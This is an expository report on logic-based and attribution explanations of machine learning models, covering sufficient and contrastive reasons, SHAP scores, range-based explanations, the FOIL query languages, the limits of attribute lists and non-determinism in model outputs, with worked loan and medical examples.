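# The limits of logic-based and attribute-level explanations of AI models

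## How explanations built from input attributes work

Explainable AI is machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. Much of it explains single decisions, such as why a model refused a particular applicant, usually by naming some of the model's inputs. Each input variable, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of one pixel, is an attribute (many papers write "feature"). Logic-based explanations pick out a set of attributes and guarantee that the decision stays the same while those attributes keep their present values. Attribution methods instead give every attribute an attribution score, a number that represents its contribution to the output. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) call these two approaches feature selection and feature attribution in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

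### The model as a function

Both approaches treat a model as a function from inputs to classes. Darwiche (2023) points out in *Logic for Explainable AI* that a classifier is essentially such a function, whether it is a decision tree, a random forest or a neural network. Here, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is an input with n attributes and f(x) is the decision. The definitions below do not depend on how the model arrives at f(x).

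A loan model with three yes-or-no attributes is small enough to check by hand. It approves an application if (adequate income AND low debt) OR guarantor. The model approves five of the eight possible combinations of attributes.

| Adequate income | Low debt | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
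| no | yes | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | approve |
| no | no | no | refuse |

The applicant whose approval needs explaining is the one in the top row, with adequate income, low debt and a guarantor.

### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of attributes which, held at their actual values, fixes the decision whatever the others are. If a = (a₁, …, aₙ) is the actual input, a set S is a sufficient reason when

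for all x: if xᵢ = aᵢ for every i in S, then f(x) = f(a).

The set {income, debt} meets this condition, because two rows of the table combine adequate income with low debt and the model approves both. The set {guarantor} also meets it, because the model approves all four applicants who have a guarantor. The set {income} does not, because the model refuses an applicant with adequate income, high debt and no guarantor.

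A sufficient reason must guarantee the model's label for all possible values of the remaining attributes. Ignatiev's *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* gives an example with a boosted-tree model that sorts animals into classes from 17 attributes. The model labels a pit viper as a reptile. Anchor, a method that searches for explanations by sampling inputs, attributed this label to four values: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. But a toad in the same dataset has all four, and the model labels it as an amphibian. A sufficient reason for the pit viper's label needs six values: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. With those fixed, the label is still "reptile" whatever values the other eleven attributes take. Anchor aims only for a high probability that the label stays the same, so the toad is a problem only for readers who want a guarantee over every input.

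Adding an attribute to a sufficient reason always gives another sufficient reason, because fixing more attributes leaves fewer inputs that could get a different prediction. The set of all attributes is therefore always sufficient, but it explains nothing. To exclude unnecessary attributes, researchers ask for reasons that are minimal in one of two senses. A reason is subset-minimal if removing any attribute would break the guarantee. It is smallest if no other reason has fewer attributes. In the loan case, {income, debt} and {guarantor} are both subset-minimal, but only {guarantor} is smallest. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining neural networks, illustrates the difference with a similar example, in which two attributes are sufficient together and a third is sufficient alone.

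Terminology varies between papers. *ExplAIner* (2026) lists "sufficient reason", "prime implicant", "minimal sufficient reason" and "abductive explanation" as names for the subset-minimal version, while other papers use "sufficient reason" for any set that passes the test, minimal or not. This report uses "sufficient reason" in the broader sense and adds "minimal" where the distinction matters.

One decision can have many minimal reasons, of different lengths. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, worked through a university admissions model with four attributes: work experience, a first-time application, a pass in the entrance exam and good grades. The model computes a probability that the student belongs in the "admit" class and admits anyone who reaches 0.5. A student with all four attributes scores 0.9971. Three minimal reasons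 explain the admission:

- experience and grades
- experience, first application and exam
- first application, exam and grades

On a real dataset, a single decision can have many minimal reasons. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one correctly classified Republican, they found 30 minimal reasons, the shortest of which contained nine votes.

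### Contrastive reasons

Someone who wants a different decision has another question, namely what would have to change. A contrastive reason is a set of attributes that can take new values, with all the others fixed, so that the decision changes:

there exists x such that xᵢ = aᵢ for every i not in S, and f(x) ≠ f(a).

*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) describes a sufficient reason as an answer to "why this class?" and a contrastive reason as an answer to "why not some other class?"

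No single change would lead to the loan applicant being refused. A guarantor alone is enough for approval, and so is adequate income combined with low debt. The applicant would be refused only after losing the guarantor and either adequate income or low debt, so the minimal contrastive reasons are {income, guarantor} and {debt, guarantor}.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the same formula, with abstract symbols for the attributes, to explain a negative decision. In loan terms, the example is an applicant with adequate income, high debt and no guarantor. The only minimal sufficient reason for the refusal is {debt, guarantor}, because high debt and the lack of a guarantor together guarantee refusal whatever the income. The minimal contrastive reasons are {debt} and {guarantor}, so either lowering the debt or adding a guarantor would be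 enough for approval.

They also stress that a contrastive reason makes a change of decision possible but does not guarantee it, because the definition requires only that some new values for its attributes would produce a different decision. This is easy to miss with yes-or-no attributes, since each attribute in a minimal contrastive reason has only one other value. But if income is an amount in euros, {income} is a contrastive reason for a refusal whenever some income would reverse it, and a modest raise may well not be enough.

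### Each family determines the other

Anyone who has all the minimal sufficient reasons for a decision can work out the minimal contrastive reasons without consulting the model again, and vice versa. One set hits another if they share at least one attribute. The minimal sufficient reasons for the approved applicant are {income, debt} and {guarantor}. A set that hits both must contain guarantor and at least one of income and debt. The minimal sets that do this are {income, guarantor} and {debt, guarantor}, which are the contrastive reasons found above. In the opposite direction, the minimal sets that hit both {income, guarantor} and {debt, guarantor} are {guarantor} and {income, debt}, which are the two minimal sufficient reasons.

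In the general case, a set S of attributes is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one attribute with every contrastive reason. If S shares no attribute with some contrastive reason C, then changes in C can flip the decision while everything in S stays fixed, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some input matches the actual one on all of S but gets a different decision. The attributes on which the two inputs differ form a contrastive reason that shares nothing with S. The minimal sufficient reasons are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive reasons. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that the minimal contrastive reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons.

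In *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2021) proved the relation between sufficient and contrastive reasons using a result on diagnosing faulty systems that Raymond Reiter published in the 1980s. In Reiter's setting, a conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given how the system behaves, and a diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would account for the behaviour. Diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of conflicts, which means that each diagnosis includes at least one component from every conflict and no longer would if any component were removed from it. Sufficient reasons correspond to conflicts and contrastive reasons to diagnoses, so existing algorithms for listing conflicts and diagnoses could list explanations after minor changes.

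The relation also holds in the admissions model, a less tidy case. The minimal sets that hit all three of its sufficient reasons are five pairs: experience with any one of the other three attributes, and grades with either the exam or the first application. The probabilities that Shih and colleagues tabulated are consistent with this. For instance, a student who lacks only experience and the exam pass scores 0.2933 and is rejected. The only other pair is first application and exam, and a student who lacks those two still scores 0.9057.

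It also follows that an attribute belongs to some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive reason. Researchers call such attributes relevant to the decision and all others irrelevant. All three attributes in the loan case are relevant.

### Finding a reason by deletion

The standard way to compute a subset-minimal sufficient reason is to start with all attributes fixed and free them one at a time. After each step, a program checks whether the remaining fixed attributes still guarantee the decision. If they do, the attribute stays free; otherwise, the program fixes it again permanently. The following two runs on the approved applicant test the attributes in different orders.

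| Run | Attribute freed | Still fixed | Approval guaranteed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | income | debt, guarantor | yes | income stays free |
| A | debt | guarantor | yes | debt stays free |
| A | guarantor | none | no | guarantor goes back |
| B | guarantor | income, debt | yes | guarantor stays free |
| B | income | debt | no | income goes back |
| B | debt | income | no | debt goes back |

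Run A ends with {guarantor} and run B ends with {income, debt}. Of the six possible orders, the two that free the guarantor first give {income, debt}, and the other four give {guarantor}. Every run takes three checks, one per attribute.

Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, explains why testing the removal of each attribute on its own is enough to prove that the final set is minimal, without searching every subset. An insufficient set stays insufficient when more attributes are removed, because adding attributes to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. If the set is insufficient without income, then so is every subset of it without income. For the same reason, an attribute that has been put back never needs a second test. The procedure is much older than explainable AI, and Marques-Silva traces it back to work by the computer scientist Leslie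 Valiant. It finds a minimal contrastive reason if it tests for contrastive reasons instead of sufficient ones.

A check on the loan model means reading a few rows of a table, but on a neural network it means solving a problem in logic or arithmetic. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) used networks whose neurons output a weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. They wrote each neuron as a linear equation with a yes-or-no variable that records which case applies. They then added the values of the fixed attributes and the requirement that the decision be different, and gave the system to a solver. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the guarantee holds. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) treats such checks as verification queries, which are calls to a program that determines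 whether a model's output stays the same over a whole region of inputs. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) still uses deletion, removing attributes one by one.

The resulting reasons can be long. In their 2018 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues explained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons on twelve datasets with 9 to 32 attributes. On average, a subset-minimal reason kept 60.5% of the attributes. The figure was 28.5% on the congressional voting data and close to 87% on a dataset about types of glass, and for some inputs no attribute could be removed. They regard this as a reasonable reduction, though a reader given eight of nine measurements as the explanation may disagree. On nine of the datasets they also computed smallest reasons, which took much more computation and were only modestly shorter, with 9.39 attributes instead of 11.42 on hepatitis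 records and 7.68 instead of 7.82 on the glass data. The use of subset-minimal reasons was therefore not the main cause of the length.

The order in which the algorithm frees attributes affects the explanation people see. The same researchers explained networks that tell two handwritten digits apart in images of 784 pixels. When the algorithm freed pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, the pixels left in the explanation were in the lower part of the image, which gives little idea of why the picture looks like a 1 or a 3. Freeing the pixels far from the centre first produced a different explanation for the same image, which the researchers thought was more helpful. Both explanations carry the same guarantee, so logic alone gives no grounds for preferring either.

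### SHAP scores

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known attribution method. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP treats the input attributes as the players and divides the model's output among them.

The method first needs a value for every set of attributes. Let v(S) be the average output of the model when the attributes in S have their actual values and the others vary according to some probability distribution:

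v(S) = E[ f(x) | xᵢ = aᵢ for every i in S ].

Here f(x) has to be a number, for example 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The SHAP score of attribute i, where N is the set of all n attributes, is then

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The second bracket is the change in the average output when attribute i is fixed in addition to those in S. The first bracket weights this change by the probability that exactly the attributes in S come before i when all n attributes are fixed one at a time in a random order. This happens in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of the n! possible orders. The score is therefore the average change from fixing i, taken over all orders. With three attributes, the weights are 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 for each of the two cases in which exactly one other attribute precedes it, and 1/3 when it comes last.

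The scores of all attributes add up to f(a) − v(∅), the difference between the actual output and the average output when no attribute is fixed. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that the Shapley formula is the only additive scoring rule that has this property and two others. An attribute absent from the input must score zero, and an attribute's score must not fall when the model changes so that the attribute contributes at least as much as before in every combination. In a linear model with independent attributes, an attribute's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its mean.

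Both approaches can be described using the function v. If the output is 1 for approval and every combination of values has nonzero probability, then S is a sufficient reason for an approval exactly when v(S) = 1. Marques-Silva (2024) expresses sufficiency this way in *Logic-Based Explainability*, as a conditional probability equal to 1. Sufficiency depends only on whether v(S) equals 1, while a SHAP score averages over sets for which it does and sets for which it doesn't. The two approaches can disagree about which attributes matter, and Létoffé and colleagues review cases in which SHAP scores mislead.

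Two teams independently began the logic-based work about a year after SHAP. Shih and colleagues published prime implicant explanations in 2018, named after the Boolean logic term for a minimal condition that makes a formula true. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva circulated their abduction-based explanations the same year and presented them at the AAAI conference in 2019. Abduction means reasoning from an observation back to assumptions that would entail it. The two definitions agree for yes-or-no models, but the methods differ. Shih's team first converts the whole model into a diagram, which can take exponential time, and then uses the diagram to explain the decision for any input. The abduction approach instead calls a solver for each decision.

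### What the definitions assume

The formulas above assume that the model is a function, with exactly one decision for every input. A model can compute probabilities and still satisfy this assumption. The admissions model computes a probability for each student, but the threshold of 0.5 turns it into one fixed decision for each combination of attributes. Decision sets, which Marques-Silva's 2022 survey mentions, can violate the assumption. They are unordered collections of if-then rules, and if two rules with different conclusions apply to the same input, the collection does not compute a function and f(a) in the definitions has no single meaning. In their 2021 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues chose a notation that could allow several predictions for one input, but then set such cases aside.

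A further assumption is that attributes can vary independently of one another. "For all x" covers every combination of values, including combinations that never occur. The definition in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* lets each free attribute take any value in its interval, whatever values the others take. The guarantee for the pit viper therefore also covers hairy, airborne, domesticated creatures with no legs, and a reason may include an attribute only to exclude animals that do not exist. Ignatiev notes that a solver can account for restrictions on the inputs if someone supplies them. Whether SHAP makes this assumption depends on the distribution used to compute v(S). Lundberg and Lee define the average conditionally on the fixed values, which accounts for dependence among attributes, but one of their simplifications for estimating it treats the attributes as independent.

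Finally, these explanations require checking statements about all inputs. A program can check eight rows one by one, but a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ versions even if each pixel is only black or white, so the program has to reason about the model's equations instead. The model must translate into constraints that a solver can handle, and the solver must finish. For large networks, this is often infeasible.

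## What a list of attribute values cannot say

Even when the solver finishes and the guarantee holds, a sufficient reason is only a list of attributes and their current values. For numerical attributes, the guarantee covers only people with exactly the same values. The list also omits how attributes relate to one another, how the model treats anyone else, and any fact that is not an input, such as the pass mark. Researchers have extended the format with ranges of values and query languages, but both extensions describe only the model's inputs and outputs.

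### Ranges of values

Darwiche uses a small decision tree that answers yes or no from a person's age and body mass index (BMI).

| Age | The tree answers yes if BMI is |
|---|---|
| under 18 | 30 or more |
| 18 to under 40 | 27 or more |
| 40 or over | 25 or more |

The decision tree outputs yes for a 42-year-old with a BMI of 28. Neither value is enough alone, because the tree outputs no for a child with a BMI of 28 and for a 42-year-old with a BMI of 20. The only minimal sufficient reason is therefore "age = 42 and BMI = 28", which repeats the input. It does not show that any age over 40 would also have given a yes.

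Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, replace each value with a set of values. An inflated explanation consists of a minimal sufficient reason S and, for each attribute j in S, a set Eⱼ that contains the actual value aⱼ, such that

for all x: if xⱼ is in Eⱼ for every j in S, then f(x) = f(a).

Each set must also be so large that adding any other value to it, while the other sets stay the same, would break the guarantee. The algorithm starts from an ordinary minimal reason and widens the set for one attribute at a time, repeating the solver's check as it goes.

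As with deletion, the order affects the result. If the algorithm widens age first, with BMI held at 28, the lower age limit can fall to 18. The lower BMI limit then has to work for everyone aged 18 or over, so it can fall only to 27. If the algorithm starts with BMI, with age held at 42, the BMI limit can fall to 25, but the age limit can then fall only to 40. One run ends with "18 or over, with a BMI of at least 27" and the other with "40 or over, with a BMI of at least 25". Both are correct, and each covers people the other misses.

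A general reason contains both. Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, introduced the idea. It is the weakest condition that guarantees the decision and that combines, using only "and" and "or", statements about single attributes that are true of the input. For the 42-year-old it is

(age ≥ 18 and BMI ≥ 27) or (age ≥ 40 and BMI ≥ 25).

A BMI of 30 or more guarantees a yes at any age, but the formula does not include this condition because someone with a BMI of 28 does not meet it. The general reason therefore explains one decision, not the whole tree. An older notion, the complete reason, can use only the input's own values. Here it gives "40 or over, with a BMI from 27 to under 30", which restates the input in terms of the tree's intervals.

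None of this helps with yes-or-no attributes. A set containing both values would not restrict the attribute, so the attribute would not belong in a minimal reason. The reasons for the loan approval are still {income, debt} and {guarantor}.

Ranges also repair a weakness of contrastive reasons, which show that some change of the named attributes would alter the decision but not which one. Darwiche's example is a patient called Lara, who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. The classifier gives a positive result for diabetics who are

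- overweight
- of normal weight, with blood type A or B
- underweight, with blood type A, B or AB

Lara's result is positive, and {weight, blood type} is a contrastive reason for it. There are six ways to change both attributes, but only three reverse the result. Ji and Darwiche's general necessary reasons are conditions that the patient meets, and violating one in any way changes the decision. Two of Lara's general necessary reasons involve weight and blood type. The condition "overweight, or type A, B or AB" fails if she has type O and is underweight or of normal weight. The condition "overweight or underweight, or type A or B" fails if she is of normal weight and has type AB or O. Together, the violations of these two conditions are exactly the three changes that reverse the result.

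To keep such reasons short, Ji and Darwiche discard any that mention more attributes than necessary, which loses some information. Two general sufficient reasons remain for Lara, "diabetes and overweight" and "diabetes and type A or B". A third condition, "diabetes, not of normal weight, and type A, B or AB", would also guarantee the result, but it is discarded because it names three attributes where two are enough. Of the three conditions, only this one covers an underweight diabetic with type AB.

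### What it costs to widen a range

For numerical attributes, Izza and colleagues' algorithm moves each limit by a fixed step until the check fails. They illustrate this with a model that grades students. The final score is the higher of the project mark and a weighted average of quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%). All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score from 7 to just under 9 earns a B. A student who scores 5 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on homework and 8 on the project gets a B, and one minimal reason is "quiz = 5 and project = 8". With a step of 0.2, the inflated version is "quiz from 0 to 6.6 and project from 7 to 8.8". The true upper limits are just under 6.67 and 9. A smaller step would get closer to them but would need more checks.

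The method widened the explanations for random forests of 100 trees on all but three of 38 datasets. An inflated explanation took an average of 7.11 seconds across the datasets, though the average on one was 144 seconds.

*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) does without the step. Its first method, Onestep, uses an optimisation solver to find the nearest value above the actual one at which the decision could change, and sets the upper limit just below it. It finds the lower limit in the same way, so each attribute takes two solver calls, however wide the range.

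Onestep can still be too greedy. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings together reach 100, in thousands of euros, and an applicant has an income of 70 and savings of 60, which leaves 30 to spare. If Onestep starts with income, it lowers the minimum income to 40, which uses up the whole margin and leaves the minimum savings at 60. The second method, Twostep, first widens each range by only a fraction of what is possible, then makes a second pass. With a fraction of one half, it ends with a minimum income of 47.5 and minimum savings of 52.5.

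The gains from this were uneven. Rocha Filho and colleagues explained linear classifiers and small neural networks on 12 datasets and counted how many inputs in the dataset each explanation covered. Their headline figure of 72.6% more coverage comes from the neural network on one dataset about types of glass, where average coverage rose from 1.46 inputs to 2.52 and the time rose from 0.34 to 0.52 seconds. On a banknote dataset, the neural network's average coverage rose from about 25 inputs to 34. But on five datasets with 13 or more attributes, the neural network's explanations covered barely more than the input being explained, with either method. These results compare Twostep with Onestep. They also argue that Onestep improves on the older stepwise algorithm, but they did not run the older one.

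### Questions about the whole model

An applicant with an income of 45 and savings of 58 also gets the loan, but neither pair of ranges above covers this case. Applicants qualify when the two amounts add up to at least 100, and no list of separate ranges can express that condition. Several pairs joined by "or" would cover more applicants, but with continuous amounts no finite number of pairs would cover everyone who qualifies.

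A more general approach is to let people ask the model their own questions in a formal language, much as they would query a database. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) proposed such a language, called FOIL (first-order interpretability logic). It handles only yes-or-no attributes, so it cannot express the sum of income and savings. But it can express logical relations between attributes and compare applicants.

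The variables in a FOIL formula stand for partial inputs, in which each attribute is 1 (yes), 0 (no) or ⊥ (left open). In the order income, debt, guarantor, the partial input (⊥, ⊥, 1) stands for all applicants with a guarantor, and (1, 1, 1) is the applicant with adequate income, low debt and a guarantor. The loan model has 27 partial inputs, of which eight are complete. FOIL has two basic predicates:

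- Pos(x) means that x is complete and the model approves it.
- x ⊆ y means that y agrees with x wherever x has a value.

Everything else uses these two and the ordinary logical symbols. For instance, Full(x), which means that x is complete, is definable as "every y with x ⊆ y equals x". Arenas and colleagues write the question "is y a sufficient reason for the decision on x?" as

SR(x, y) = Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ ∀z [ (y ⊆ z ∧ Full(z)) → (Pos(x) ↔ Pos(z)) ].

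This formula restates the earlier definition in the new notation, where z ranges over all complete inputs that agree with y. For x = (1, 1, 1), the formula is true of (⊥, ⊥, 1), which stands for {guarantor}, and false of (1, ⊥, ⊥), which stands for {income}.

Other formulas express questions about the model rather than about one decision. Arenas and colleagues show how to ask whether two applicants can differ only in protected attributes, such as gender or marital status, and get different decisions. In the loan model, if having a guarantor counted as protected, the answer would be yes, because (1, 0, 1) gets the loan and (1, 0, 0) does not. A single sufficient reason could not answer this question, because it covers only inputs that share its values. Arenas and colleagues acknowledge that this test captures only one simple kind of bias.

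They also built a prototype for decision trees that handles numerical attributes by dividing them into intervals. The boundaries have to come from both the tree and the query. For example, a tree that splits at ages 16 and 24 puts 17 and 19 in the same interval, but a query about people aged 18 or under needs a boundary between them. In tests of the core system on trees with up to 1,000 leaves and 350 yes-or-no attributes, random queries took 0.213 seconds on average and never more than 2.5 seconds.

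### What FOIL cannot express

FOIL can define subset-minimal sufficient reasons, since ⊆ is enough to express that no smaller part of a reason is also sufficient. But Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* that no FOIL formula picks out the sufficient reasons with the fewest attribute values for every decision tree.

The proof in *ExplAIner* uses models with the same shape as the loan model. The attributes form two blocks, and the model approves an input if all attributes in at least one block are 1. An input with only 1s has two minimal reasons, one per block. Both are smallest if the blocks are equally long, but only the first is if the second block has one more attribute. A fixed formula has a fixed depth of nested "for all" and "there exists", which limits how far it can count. If the blocks are long enough, the formula cannot distinguish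 equal blocks from blocks that differ by one, so it gives the wrong answer for one of the two models about whether the second reason is smallest. A formula written for the loan model, whose blocks have two attributes and one, could get the right answer, but it would fail on larger models.

FOIL cannot express SHAP scores either, for a related reason. Computing these scores requires counting the completions of a partial input that the model classifies as positive, then combining the counts over all sets of attributes. Arenas and colleagues suggest that extending FOIL with counting and recursion could allow it to express them.

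Both later papers add a predicate that compares two partial inputs by how many values they contain. If z ≺ y means that z has fewer values than y, then

Smallest(x, y) = SR(x, y) ∧ ∀z [ z ≺ y → ¬SR(x, z) ].

For the approved applicant, this picks out (⊥, ⊥, 1) and rejects (1, 1, ⊥).

### What a query costs

Extra expressive power makes queries even harder to evaluate, and this is already hard in FOIL. For example, FOIL can express the question of whether a partial input has an approved completion that would stay approved after any single change. In the loan model, only (1, 1, 1) is stable in this way, so the answer for applicants without a guarantor is no. Arenas and colleagues showed in 2021 that this question is NP-hard even for decision trees, which people often regard as easy to interpret, so no algorithm can answer it in polynomial time for all trees unless P = NP.

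SAT solvers, which search for yes-or-no values that make a formula true, often handle NP-hard problems well in practice. But FOIL formulas can alternate "there exists" and "for all" many times, and each alternation can make the problem harder. Under standard assumptions, some FOIL queries on decision trees need more than a polynomial number of calls to a solver. FOIL's successors restrict how formulas can use these quantifiers.

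| Language | Models it covers | Smallest reasons? | Cost of a fixed query |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL | any with yes-or-no attributes | no | for some queries, more than polynomially many solver calls |
| DT-FOIL | decision trees | no | polynomial time |
| Q-DT-FOIL | decision trees | yes | a fixed number of solver calls to check an answer |
| OPT-DT-FOIL | decision trees | yes | polynomially many solver calls to find an answer |
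| ExplAIner | those with fast region checks | yes | a fixed number of solver calls to check an answer |
| Opt-FOIL | those with fast region checks | yes | polynomially many solver calls to find an answer |

DT-FOIL takes little compute to evaluate because its "for all" and "there exists" range only over the nodes of the tree, which are few compared with the number of partial inputs. Q-DT-FOIL adds quantifiers that range over all partial inputs, but doesn't allow "for all" and "there exists" to alternate. Checking a proposed answer is then fairly easy, though finding one can be much harder. OPT-DT-FOIL solves this by having the user specify a condition and an order of preference, such as "sufficient reasons, fewest attributes first". The program uses the solver to find anything that meets the condition, then something better, and stops when nothing better exists.

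Arenas and colleagues ran such queries in 2023 on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of attributes, in seconds. Some of the answers would be hard to guess from a sufficient reason. In tests on trees of 500 leaves trained to recognise handwritten digits, adding one white pixel changed the decision on an image of a 3, while flipping every pixel did not change the decision on an image of an 8. For a tree that detects the digit 1, a set of pixels around the centre determined the decision on every possible image. Their program does not cover the whole language because the general method for some formulas is too slow to use.

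*ExplAIner*, from July 2026, extends these results beyond trees to any model for which there is a fast way to check whether it approves all completions of a partial input, or refuses them all. Decision trees and certain logical circuits allow this check, but general neural networks are not known to. An applicant can be given a sufficient reason without asking a question, but a query language requires someone to decide what to ask, so it is most useful to an auditor or developer who already suspects something.

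### Facts outside the input

Even perfect answers to all such queries would only describe f, the function from inputs to decisions, without explaining why f is as it is. In one of Darwiche's examples, a classifier uses three medical tests to classify a patient as pregnant if the probability of pregnancy is at least 0.90. The probability before any test is 0.87, but it could be anywhere between 0.684 and 0.970 without changing any decision. A model for a very different group of patients could therefore have the same sufficient reasons for every decision.

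The threshold itself can determine the decision. Suppose a lender earns 100 euros when a borrower repays a loan and loses 900 when the borrower defaults. If p is the probability of repayment, the expected profit is 100p − 900(1 − p), which is at least zero when p ≥ 0.9. The lender refuses an applicant with p = 0.88. If a default lost the lender only 600 euros, the threshold would be about 0.857, and the same applicant, with the same attributes, would get the loan.

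The decision can also depend on the other applicants. If the lender has money for two loans and gives them to the applicants with the highest scores, an applicant who scores 70 gets a loan when the others score 80 and 60, but not when they score 80 and 75. If the lender settles ties by lot, the decision can also depend on the draw, which isn't among any applicant's attributes.

One response is to count these facts as inputs. The explanation could then be "probability 0.88, threshold 0.90", and the definitions would still apply. This works for the threshold and, with more effort, for competitors' scores. But it does not explain why the threshold is 0.90, which in the example depends on the cost of a default and the lender's aim of not losing money.

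Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in *Mathematical Decisions and Non-Causal Elements of Explainable AI* (2019) that accounts of algorithmic decisions need other kinds of explanation, including structural and optimality explanations. A structural explanation appeals to the mathematical form of the problem. If three people apply and there is money for two loans, at least one must be refused, whatever their attributes. An optimality explanation shows that an outcome is the best one for a given objective under given constraints, as the profit calculation does for the threshold of 0.9. Explanations like these let applicants raise objections that they could not raise if they knew only that their debt was too high. An applicant who learns that the threshold follows from a loss of 900 euros per default can ask whether that figure is right, or whether profit should be the only aim.

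A sufficient reason also leaves out the training data behind a rule. The loan model approves everyone with a guarantor, perhaps because past borrowers with guarantors repaid. If those borrowers were mostly from wealthy families, there would be grounds to doubt the rule, but every sufficient reason would stay the same.

### Hidden assumptions and the case for short lists

Applicants often want to know what to do next, and attribute lists seem well suited to that. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan examined this use in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). Their term "feature-highlighting explanations" covers both contrastive explanations and the "principal reasons" that US credit law requires lenders to give. They found that the usefulness of such explanations depends on several assumptions that are easy to overlook:

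- A change in an attribute corresponds to something a person can do. Lara cannot change her blood type, and a new job that raises income also resets the length of employment.
- The distribution of the training data is enough to put different attributes on a common scale. To call one change smaller than another, someone has to compare 5,000 euros of income with a year of employment, and the answer differs from person to person.
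- The attributes matter only for this decision. Selling a car to pay off debt may secure the loan and cost the applicant a job.
- The model stays the same while the person acts on the advice.
- The model is monotonic, so that going further in the recommended direction never hurts.
- There are only two possible outcomes.

The last two are largely technical, and the extensions above can relax them. Ranges show where an increase stops helping. For models with more than two outcomes, Darwiche describes merging some of the outcomes into one class. Suppose a lender can grant a large loan, grant a small one or refuse. An applicant granted a small loan who asks what would change the decision might get advice that leads to refusal. Merging "small loan" and "refused" solves this, since any change that leaves the merged class leads to a large loan.

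Logic does not help determine what actions would change an attribute, how to compare changes in different attributes on a common scale, or how a change would affect the rest of someone's life, because these depend on information about the person, not the model. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan see a paradox in this. The explanations are supposed to respect people's autonomy, but to make them useful, the decision maker has to make assumptions about what people can and want to change, or collect more data about their lives. Since one decision usually has many valid explanations, whoever selects one also has considerable power over what the applicant does next.

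They also set out the advantages of a list of attributes, which is short, works for a model of any complexity, does not require the lender to disclose the model, and shows people what would have had to be different. An applicant refused for high debt and no guarantor can look for a guarantor without knowing anything about default costs, and the profit calculation would not help them do this.

The richer explanations also reveal more of the model, and lenders are willing to explain decisions only if they can keep some of it secret. "Age = 42 and BMI = 28" reveals one point at which the tree outputs yes. The general reason for the same decision reveals four of the tree's thresholds, ages 18 and 40 and BMIs 25 and 27, and a few more such reasons would be enough to reconstruct the tree. A short list is therefore a reasonable choice for an applicant who accepts the rule and wants to meet it, but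 someone who wants to challenge the rule needs the thresholds and the reasons for them, which the lender has the strongest motive to withhold.

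## Decisions that involve chance

Even a lender that disclosed its thresholds and the reasons for them could not fully explain a decision that depended partly on chance. The definitions of sufficient and contrastive reasons assume that someone who applies twice with the same attributes gets the same decision both times. Some systems break this assumption deliberately, by including a random draw, and others break it by accident.

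### Why the same input can give different outputs

Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022) distinguish non-deterministic processes from stochastic ones in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*. A process is non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs. It is stochastic if probability theory also describes how the outputs vary, as with a coin toss. Their example of non-determinism that is not stochastic is PyTorch, a machine learning library that chooses during a run how to carry out its calculations quickly. These choices can affect the result and are not guaranteed to follow a probability distribution. Cooper and colleagues focus mainly on training, where chance can produce a different model each time, and treat a finished model as deterministic.

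That assumption may not hold for language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and a program called a sampler draws the next token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The draws are random by design, but anyone who saves the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, can repeat them. At temperature zero, the program always takes the token with the highest score, so there is no draw.

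Outputs can still differ at temperature zero because computers round after each addition, which can make a sum depend on the order of its terms. If a program keeps only two significant digits, (100 + 4) + 4 gives 100, but 100 + (4 + 4) gives 110. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that servers process several people's requests together in a batch, and that the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The same batch gives the same result each time, but users cannot control which batch their requests join. Saving the seed does not prevent this, because the sampler does not cause the difference.

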